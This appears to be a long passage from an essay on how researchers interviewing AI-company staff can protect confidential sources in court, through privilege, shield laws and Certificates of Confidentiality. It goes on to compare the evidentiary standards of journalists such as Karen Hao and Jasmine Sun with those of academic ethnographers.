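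Catherine Herridge's case shows how a private litigant can overcome the privilege. In 2017 she reported for Fox News on an FBI investigation of Yanping Chen, a scientist whom prosecutors never charged. Chen sued the government for leaking her records and wanted Herridge to name her source. In *Chen v. FBI* (2025), Judge Katsas applied two tests from earlier cases, which asked whether the information was central to the claim and whether Chen had exhausted the reasonable alternatives. Chen had questioned 18 current and former officials under oath and obtained written declarations from 22, without finding the leaker. Herridge didn't dispute that Chen had passed both tests. She argued that the court should also weigh the public's interest in the news against a claim that might be worth only $1,000, but the court refused.

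A judge fined Herridge $800 a day for contempt, but suspended the fines in August 2026 while Herridge asked the Supreme Court to hear her appeal. In *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources*, Stern (2026), who works for a press freedom group that wants the Court to take the case, expected the justices to decide whether to do so as early as December. If they take it, they would directly consider the reporter's privilege for the first time since *Branzburg*, and their ruling could strengthen or weaken legal protection for scholars as well as reporters.

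In 2025 and 2026 the Justice Department reportedly subpoenaed journalists at several newspapers, including the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, to find out who had leaked national security information. It withdrew the subpoenas in June and July 2026 after the newspapers challenged them. Techdirt reports that prosecutors gave up in the New York Times' case after a long hearing at which Judge Arun Subramanian pointed out many faults in their subpoenas. The withdrawals spared the reporters but left no ruling that anyone else can rely on.

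### Which shield laws cover academics

Whether a state's shield law covers a sociologist depends mainly on how the law defines a journalist. Delaware's definition includes scholars and educators, as long as gathering information for the public is their livelihood or takes up enough of their time. Minnesota protects people who gather information for publication, even if they don't work for a news organization, so a university researcher could reasonably claim protection there.

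New York's law protects professional journalists who work for news outlets, which leaves out most academics. California's covers people connected with newspapers, magazines, other periodicals and broadcasters. A sociologist might argue that an academic journal is a periodical, but she can't safely promise interviewees that a judge will agree. Her best argument in many federal civil cases is still the First Amendment one that succeeded in *Cusumano*. That decision binds only federal courts in the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, three other New England states and Puerto Rico, but judges elsewhere may follow it.

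### Certificates of Confidentiality

Health researchers in the United States can have much stronger protection. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and some other federal health agencies issue Certificates of Confidentiality, which forbid researchers to disclose identifiable, sensitive information about participants in any federal, state or local legal proceeding, including criminal cases, unless the participant consents. Researchers cannot choose to waive this protection, as reporters can with a reporter's privilege.

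Congress defined identifiable information to include anything that carries even a very small risk that someone could combine it with other data to work out who a person is. A transcript therefore stays protected after the name is removed. This matters for AI workers because their colleagues may recognize them from a few details.

The Certificates still allow researchers to make reports that other laws require, such as reports of child abuse or certain infectious diseases, and to share data for other research that follows the rules on human participants. Participants can tell anyone what they said, and an employer's lawyers can question them under oath about the events they described. Courts have had few chances to test the Certificates, particularly since Congress strengthened them in 2016.

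A study of AI workplaces could get a Certificate if it is about health. NIH-funded studies that collect this kind of information have received one automatically since 2017. Researchers without federal funding can apply, but NIH expects the subject to fall within the government's health research. A study of stress and depression among people who test models for dangerous behavior should have a good chance, but a study of who decides on release dates probably wouldn't qualify, even if its participants had more to lose. Adding a few questions about sleep to qualify would be a bad idea, because a judge might doubt that the Certificate covered the rest of the interview.

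### A Canadian judge reads the interview

Canadian courts decide such claims case by case with a test named after the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. The person resisting disclosure has to show four things:

1. The conversation took place in confidence.
2. The relationship depends on that confidence.
3. The relationship is one that the public has an interest in protecting.
4. The harm of disclosure outweighs its value in reaching the truth.

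Two criminologists at the University of Ottawa, Colette Parent and Chris Bruckert, passed this test in 2014. Their research on sex work included a 2007 interview with a man under the pseudonym "Jimmy". After police arrested Luka Magnotta for murder in 2012, the former research assistant who had done the interview told them that Jimmy was Magnotta, and they got a warrant for the recording and transcript. A Quebec judge read the interview, found that it had little bearing on the case, and kept it from the police.

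The two professors did better than Boston College's researchers, though both cases involved murder investigations. Canadian law gave the judge a reason to weigh the value of research, but the content of the interview mattered at least as much. If Magnotta had discussed plans to kill someone, the professors would probably have failed the fourth part of the test. The case also shows that a promise of confidentiality depends on everyone who knows the secret, including assistants who leave the project.

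### Subpoenas in the fight between Musk and OpenAI

No subpoena for a social scientist's interviews with AI company staff appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI did something similar, though, when it subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it. Elon Musk was suing to stop the company's change to a for-profit structure, and OpenAI suggested that he was behind some of the criticism. By October 2025 at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

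One of them was The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston. It had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report based partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, by the journalist Hayden Field (2025), reports that OpenAI asked for the names of all the group's funders and for any documents or communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. To comply fully, the group would have had to hand over its records of those conversations. A similar request could easily cover a sociologist's interviews about how the company makes decisions.

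OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company was defending itself against a competitor who wanted to damage it, and that groups opposing its restructuring might have had Musk's backing. It was fair to ask whether Musk had paid them, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed everything they had written about its structure. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests would have a chilling effect and would be expensive to comply with or to fight.

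In August 2025 a judge also complained about the scope of what OpenAI was seeking. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the court temporarily blocked further requests about Musk's offer to buy OpenAI that month. Johnston avoided handing over everything, at least at first. A jury later threw out Musk's suit, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. None of this produced a known ruling on whether conversations with former AI staff are privileged.

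When Johnston tried to buy insurance against future legal costs, every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one of them because of the dispute. Encode, another small nonprofit, found lawyers who worked for free. An academic can usually turn to a university's lawyers, but those lawyers represent the university. Boston College, for example, chose not to appeal the order to hand over its interviews with Dolours Price, a former IRA member, and left the two researchers to contest it without the college.

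### A developer wants a sociologist's interviews

Suppose a sociologist interviews 30 employees of a frontier AI developer and publishes an article that identifies them only by pseudonyms. In it, several testers say managers released a model despite a serious warning. A customer harmed by the model sues the developer in federal court in San Francisco and quotes the article. The developer subpoenas the sociologist's recordings, transcripts, notes and the list linking names to pseudonyms.

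A researcher who receives a subpoena for her interviews must keep everything, because destroying evidence at that point can be a crime. She should call the university's lawyers the same day, since they may have only two weeks to object in writing. If her consent form allows it, she should also tell the participants, who may want their own lawyers.

Her lawyers can show that she did the interviews to publish research, which is what mattered in *Cusumano*. In 1993, the Ninth Circuit protected an investigative book author in a civil case, *Shoen v. Shoen*, so she doesn't have to be a newspaper reporter. She promised confidentiality in writing, and no manager sat in on the interviews.

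The developer will say it can't answer anonymous accusations without knowing who made them. But the lawsuit depends on whether there was a warning and what managers did about it. The developer can learn both from its own test results and messages, and its lawyers can interview the managers, so it doesn't need the sociologist. The sociologist's lawyers can also argue that the quotations are hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof that they are true. If the judge doesn't let the customer use them, the developer has much less to rebut.

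Disclosure would do more harm than in the Netscape case, because this developer could dismiss the people it identified, while Microsoft had no power over Netscape's staff. A court could allow only the developer's outside lawyers to see the interviews, but employees might not trust this, and the next sociologist would find it harder to recruit anyone.

 The sociologist should be able to keep most of the material from the developer, but perhaps not all of it. The judge would probably refuse the request for the whole collection and might read a few transcripts privately. If one contained something important that the developer couldn't get elsewhere, she might have to produce that passage without the speaker's name. No court has decided a case quite like this, and different facts could change the result:

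- If the sociologist testifies as a paid expert for the customer, she generally has to disclose the facts and data behind her opinion, so she can't keep the interviews out of the case.
- If one of the 30 interviewees is suing the developer, it has a much better claim to that person's interview, because it can compare what she said then with what she says in court.
- If the developer paid for the study under a contract that gives it the recordings, it may not need a subpoena.
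- If a grand jury wants the interviews, *Branzburg* applies and she will probably lose, although a judge may still remove irrelevant material.
- If she deleted the recordings and the list on a planned date, before she had any reason to expect a lawsuit, she has far less to hand over. The developer's lawyers could still ask her under oath what she remembers.

### What a consent form can promise

Before the Belfast Project began, Boston College's librarian warned Moloney that the college might not be able to resist a court order. Moloney's contract therefore required that interviewees be promised confidentiality only "to the extent American law allows". The forms interviewees signed left those words out and gave each of them "the ultimate power of release". The First Circuit called the situation "clearly avoidable" but added that better forms wouldn't have stopped the subpoenas.

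The missing phrase wouldn't have told a former IRA member much anyway. An AI worker deciding whether to describe an ignored warning needs something more specific, such as this:

> We will not name you or your employer in anything we publish. Within 30 days, we will delete the recording and the list that links your name to your transcript. Before then, and possibly afterwards, a court could order us to hand over what we have or to say what we remember. If someone demands this, we will tell you unless the law forbids it, and the university will ask the court to refuse or limit the demand.

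The researcher can include the last promise only if the university has agreed in writing to pay for the lawyers. She shouldn't write that she will go to jail to protect a source unless she means it. She also has to check that her funder and ethics board allow her to delete the recordings, and remember to delete the copies in backups and transcription services. Field and colleagues promised to anonymize transcripts within 48 hours, which leaves little time for anyone to obtain the names in them by subpoena. But invitations, calendar entries and video call records can still show who took part long after the transcripts are anonymized.

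Researchers who have a Certificate of Confidentiality can promise in the consent form that they will refuse to identify participants in any American court, and they should list the exceptions there. If they don't have one, they can promise to be careful about what they keep and to make an honest effort to resist court demands for it.

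## How these studies differ from journalism

Reporters also interview AI workers and often promise not to name them. But reporters usually want to find out what a particular company did, and they name the company. Social scientists usually hide the company's name to protect participants, because they want to know how a kind of workplace operates. Journalism can therefore establish that a named company did a particular thing on a particular date. Studies that hide the name can show a pattern and how it comes about, but readers rarely learn which company was studied.

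### Usual practice on each side

| | Reporters | Academic interviewers | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | People who saw an event or have documents about it | People in a certain role, ideally a varied group | Reporters are more likely to reach a witness, academics to hear a range of views |
| Questions | Different for each source | A fixed list with follow-ups | Tailored questions help to pin down an event, and fixed ones make answers comparable |
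| Consent | Terms agreed with each source | A standard form, usually approved by an ethics board | Standard terms protect people more evenly but may rule out using a revealing detail |
| Company names | Usually published | Usually hidden | Outsiders can check a claim only if they know whom it concerns |
| Quote approval | Discouraged in many newsrooms | Often offered | Approval catches mistakes but lets people withdraw their frankest remarks |
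| Corroboration | Other witnesses or documents for important claims | Comparison between interviews | Reporters are more likely to test whether an event happened |
| Right of reply | Offered to the people and companies criticized | Rarely offered to the company | A reply can expose an error or add a missing explanation |
| Time to publication | Hours for news, years for some books | Often a year or more | Fast work describes the company as it is now, while slow work leaves more time for analysis |
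| Published method | Often a short note | A methods section, sometimes with the questions | Readers can judge an academic sample more easily |

Reporters have their own terms for consent. "On background" usually means that the reporter may use what a source says but not name them. "Off the record" usually means that the reporter may not publish it. Karen Hao, who has covered AI for several American publications, keeps a spreadsheet for each investigation. It lists everyone she has approached, whether they replied, and sometimes the terms they agreed on, she says in *‘Every Reporter has an AI Story to Tell’*, an interview published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

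Hao also recommends "no surprises" emails, in which a reporter tells people before publication what a story will say about them. An academic who hides the company's name can't easily do this, because asking the company for its side could reveal that its staff have talked. The study may therefore leave out the company's explanation, even if it is a good one.

### What Hao could establish about OpenAI

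Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on correspondence, documents and about 300 interviews with around 260 people. According to Hendrix's *Decolonizing the Future* (2025), 90 of these people were current or former OpenAI staff, and another 40 had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or Scale AI.

OpenAI itself gave Hao little access. She spent three days there in 2019 for a profile in *MIT Technology Review*. She told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that the company tightly controlled what she saw and whom she met, and refused her further interviews after the profile appeared. She thinks many technology companies feed information to reporters in exchange for favorable stories. Academics who depend on a company for data are under similar pressure.

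When Karen Hao began *Empire of AI*, OpenAI discussed taking part for almost six months and then declined. *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), a Mashable interview reposted by Creative Collaboration, reports that she hesitated to contact staff during the negotiations and came to wonder whether the company was suggesting it might cooperate in order to limit whom she approached. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, never gave her an interview, according to NPR's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book Empire of AI* (2025). A social scientist negotiating with a company's communications department could lose months in the same way.

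Hao relied mostly on individuals, as university interviewers do, but she used their accounts differently. *Sam Altman's track record of manipulation*, a collection of passages from her book, includes an episode from 2022. Hao reports that Microsoft released GPT-4 to some users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review such releases. Altman then spent a day with OpenAI's directors and described the review process without mentioning the breach. One director learned of it from an employee.

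The passage names the companies, the model, the country and the safeguard, so Microsoft or OpenAI could dispute it, and a court could ask for the board's records. In another episode, from 2023, Altman told Mira Murati, a senior executive, that he thought the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board's review. Murati asked Jason Kwon, who oversaw that team, and he had no idea where Altman had got that impression. An interviewer needs several people from one company to compare accounts like this, and most academic samples include too few people from any one company.

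Ali and colleagues studied a similar question, what happens when ethical review gets in the way of a launch. Their participants described reviews that came too late and leaders who wouldn't delay a release. Because the participants came from different companies and described similar incentives, the study can explain why this keeps happening. But readers don't know who Kate's employer is, so they can't ask it for its launch records. If we had only this study, any company could say it was about somebody else.

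Hao's episode has the opposite limitation because it covers one release in one country, which might have been an unusual mistake. It doesn't show how often companies skip reviews or whether launch pressure caused this case. The academic study makes launch pressure a plausible explanation, but its participants mostly worked on the ethics of ordinary products, so that explanation may not apply to the release in India.

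Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, also about Altman and OpenAI, provides some independent support for Hao's reporting. Transformer's *Book Review* reports that *Empire of AI* corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book. The two accounts agree even though OpenAI cooperated with Hagey, according to Altman, and didn't cooperate with Hao. They aren't fully independent, because the same former employees may have talked to both writers.

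### An error that a reader could find

Hao also made a large mistake in *Empire of AI*, writing that a data center Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's roughly 88,000 residents. Hao (2025) later explained that a government document had labeled the residents' water use as liters when the figures were in cubic meters, which are a thousand times larger. With the correct units, the data center could use 5.33 billion liters a year, about 1.05 times the 5.10 billion the residents used.

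Simple arithmetic would have exposed the problem, because the mislabeled figure meant that each resident used about 0.16 liters of water a day, less than a glass, for drinking, washing and everything else. Hao accepted that she should have checked whether the numbers made sense.

Andy Masley, who leads an effective altruism organization in Washington according to WIRED (2025), raised the problem about six months after the book came out. He and Hao still disagree about the corrected comparison. Masley estimates in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that the data center uses about 22% as much water as the city. Hao uses the maximum that Google would be allowed to draw, because researchers don't agree on how much to subtract from it and companies can later ask for more.

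Masley could find the error because the book named the town and the project. If an academic had written about "a town in South America" and "a large technology company", readers might never have found the mistake. A document also isn't automatically better evidence than an interview, since a resident asked about the figure might have noticed that it was absurd.

### Jasmine Sun's "anthropology of disruption"

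Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, works more like an ethnographer. On her website, she calls her approach an "anthropology of disruption" and says she spends her time interviewing AI researchers and eavesdropping at house parties. She knows the industry from the inside because she has been a product manager and an AI policy researcher, according to Omidyar Network's *Jasmine Sun*.

For one project, Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers at frontier AI developers, some friends and some strangers, for an hour each. She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI, and almost all said they had no idea (Qureshi 2026, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*). Most of the people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace a great many workers within a few years.

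Sun then asked why they were building it. Some believed AI would eventually cure diseases and free people from work. Many thought someone else would build it if they didn't, and some wanted a financial stake before their own labor lost its value. Field and colleagues mainly asked researchers at frontier developers how AI research might become automated, so Sun's conversations add some insight into how people justify their jobs to themselves.

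Like an ethnographer, Sun also pays attention to jokes. People in the industry joke about a "permanent underclass" of people who will have no economic power once AI does most work. Sun thinks few believe in it literally, but she has met many young people who took jobs at AI companies partly because they feared ending up in it. A friend at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's PhD cohort had decided to finish early to take such jobs. That would be useful evidence that people act on the fear behind the joke, but it comes from one friend. A researcher would want to count the students and ask each of them why.

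Her work lacks several things readers could expect from an academic study. In the interview with Qureshi, she didn't say how many researchers she had asked about the 17-year-old, how many had refused to talk, or how many made up "almost everyone". She described an "influential" person who worried that humans, whom he called monkeys, might still be in charge after AI surpassed them. Readers can't judge how influential he is without knowing his name or position. Sun doesn't think his view is common at AI companies. Although "eavesdropping" may be a joke, an ethics board would want to know whether the other guests knew she was working. Gusterson, by contrast, told people in Livermore who he was, even in bars.

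Field and colleagues published their questions and a list of participants, so another team could ask a similar group the same questions. Sun's conversations may have been franker, since some were with friends and all were off the record, but another interviewer couldn't repeat them closely enough to tell whether the answers had changed.

Her published reporting is broader than these private conversations. Sun (2026), in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China*, says a *New York Times* essay on the underclass took two and a half months and more than 50 interviews with technical researchers, economists and people in policy. She told Qureshi that she tries to interview every group with an interest in a subject, and sometimes asks Claude whether each group would consider her draft fair. Asking members of those groups would be a better test.

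### Alice Goffman and the hospital arrests

Some critics want academic ethnographers to meet standards of proof closer to those of reporters or courts. The best-known dispute over this began with *On the Run* (2014), Alice Goffman's ethnography of wanted men in Philadelphia.

In one scene, Goffman describes visiting a hospital where a friend's girlfriend had just given birth. Police arrested the friend and two other new fathers, according to Marginal Revolution's *HIPAA, the Police, and Goffman’s On the Run* (2015). The Faculty Lounge's *Goffman Debunked Again* (2015) quotes a passage in which the officers told Goffman they had brought in a shooting victim and, "as was their custom", had checked the names of men on the visitors' list.

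Steven Lubet, a law professor and former defense lawyer, found this hard to believe. In *Ethics On The Run*, he argued that too many incidents in the book seemed unlikely to have happened as Goffman described them. Spokespeople for the Philadelphia police and hospitals denied that officers checked visitors' lists, according to La Vie des idées (2016). Their denials are some evidence, but institutions have reason to deny embarrassing practices, and a spokesperson may not know what officers do at night. Lubet also accused Goffman of taking part in a plot to kill a rival gang member, which she denied.

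*Philadelphia Magazine* looked for similar cases and found arrests at hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin and western Pennsylvania. The reporter Gideon Lewis-Kraus then wrote that a short internet search had turned up more examples. Lubet tried to repeat the search and found three arrests in maternity wards, in Dallas, New Orleans and Brockton, but none in which officers had run visitors' names as Goffman described, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Go Ask Alice* (2016).

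None of these searches could show whether police arrested three men on one floor that evening. Arrests elsewhere show only that police sometimes arrest people in hospitals. An arrest report or court file could have supported Goffman's account, but she had given people pseudonyms, so outsiders couldn't simply look up the records. Her observation may have been accurate, but readers had little besides her word for it.

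People also disagreed about how credible the book remained after this scrutiny. The anthropology blog post *Committing Crimes during Fieldwork* (Savage Minds, 2015) considered Goffman "more or less vindicated" because journalists had confirmed her account, though it left the hospital claim unresolved. It described the dispute as a clash between two professions with different rules.

### What ethnographers owe their readers

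Lubet extended his criticism to other ethnographers in *Interrogating Ethnography* (2017). One of his recommendations is that researchers present a rumor as something participants believe, and report it as fact only if they have traced its source. In *Parsing Fact and Perception in Ethnography* (2021), he gives the example of a rumor among Donald Trump's supporters that Joe Biden would limit Americans to one hamburger a month. An ethnographer could learn a lot from people's willingness to believe this, but shouldn't report that the limit was coming.

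Pedro Monteiro and Thomas Roulet replied in a review that Lubet had misunderstood the method. They describe ethnography as interpretive work that aims at "a theoretical narrative of social life" (quoted in Lubet 2018, *A Fairly Critical Review of Interrogating Ethnography*). Lubet called this disingenuous and said they had attributed someone else's words to him. Michael Burawoy, who developed the extended case method, answered Lubet in the magazine *Contexts* with the essay "Empiricism and Its Fallacies". Annex Sociology Podcast's *Interrogating Ethnography* discusses the essay.

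*Trying Lubet's ethnography* argues that "evidence" means different things in law, journalism and research, and that Lubet's book deals mainly with studies of cities. A criminal court has to decide whether one person committed a particular act, while an ethnographer may need to know only whether a process is real, and can learn that from many small observations, none of which would convince a jury.

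Monteiro and Roulet's defense works for some claims in *On the Run* but not others. Wanted men who believe that police check hospital visitors' lists may avoid hospitals whether or not the belief is true. A study of how fear of arrest affects families could use that belief as evidence. But the claim that police routinely check the lists is about what police do, so calling the book interpretive doesn't make it better supported.

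Suppose several engineers at an AI company tell a researcher that managers deleted the results of a failed safety test. She can report that staff distrust their managers and describe how they act on that distrust. To state as fact that managers deleted the results, she would need a witness or a record, whatever her theoretical approach. Without either, she can report only that the engineers said so.

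### Is academic research more systematic?

Academic interviewers usually compare answers more systematically than reporters do. They ask people the same core questions and label every transcript, so they can count how many people disagreed. Hao told Hendrix that some of the people she interviewed love Altman and some hate him, while researchers who code their interviews would normally report how many people were in each group.

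Coding doesn't verify what people said, though. Suppose 12 of 25 participants mention the deleted results, and two researchers independently label the same 12 passages. Their agreement shows that they applied the label consistently. But if all 12 participants had read the same message in a company chat channel, there would be only one source, and it could be wrong. A good reporter would ask each person how they knew and then try to find whoever wrote the message.

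A reporter may also interview far more people. Hao had 90 sources from OpenAI, more than three times the total number of interviewees in the average interview study. They could describe the same meetings and managers, which makes her work better suited to reconstructing events at the company. But her sources aren't necessarily representative, since people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, and a reporter following a story has reason to keep looking for people who can confirm it. Before she wrote the book, Hao had also argued that the AI industry behaved like a colonial power. She was open with OpenAI about her critical perspective, but it may still have influenced what she found.

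### Combining the two

Reporters could adopt some academic habits with little extra work. Hao's spreadsheets already record whom she approached and who replied, so she could publish how many people refused and still name no one. Sun could publish her questions and say how many researchers answered each one. Those numbers would help readers assess a claim about what "most" people in the industry think better than another anonymous quotation would.

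Like reporters, academics could note how each participant knew about an event and look for a second source who didn't hear about it from the first. For a serious accusation, an independent fact-checker could read the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. The researcher could also ask several companies to respond to the general finding, letting them explain without revealing whose staff had talked.

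The two kinds of work can also build on each other. Starting from Hao's report about India, a sociologist could interview release managers at several developers about who can approve an exception to a safety review, and what happens when someone releases a model without a review. If many managers described the same weakness, a reporter could ask a named developer when it completed each review for its latest model, and look for documents or witnesses to check the answer. Together they might learn how reviews fail and whether one failed at that company.

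A sociologist and a reporter shouldn't exchange participants' names or interview transcripts. Someone who agreed to take part in research hasn't agreed to become a news source, and a reporter's notes may have different legal protection from a researcher's. The sociologist could instead give participants the reporter's contact details and let them decide whether to get in touch.

Publishing in both forms would also reach more people. Gamwell and Surles (2026), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, argue that anthropology lost public relevance partly because anthropologists retreated from telling stories to the public. A researcher who spends a year at an AI company could write a magazine article for general readers and a paper for colleagues that describes the full method. She would have to plan both before asking for consent, since a participant may agree to appear in a journal that few coworkers read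 but not in a magazine that many of them would see.
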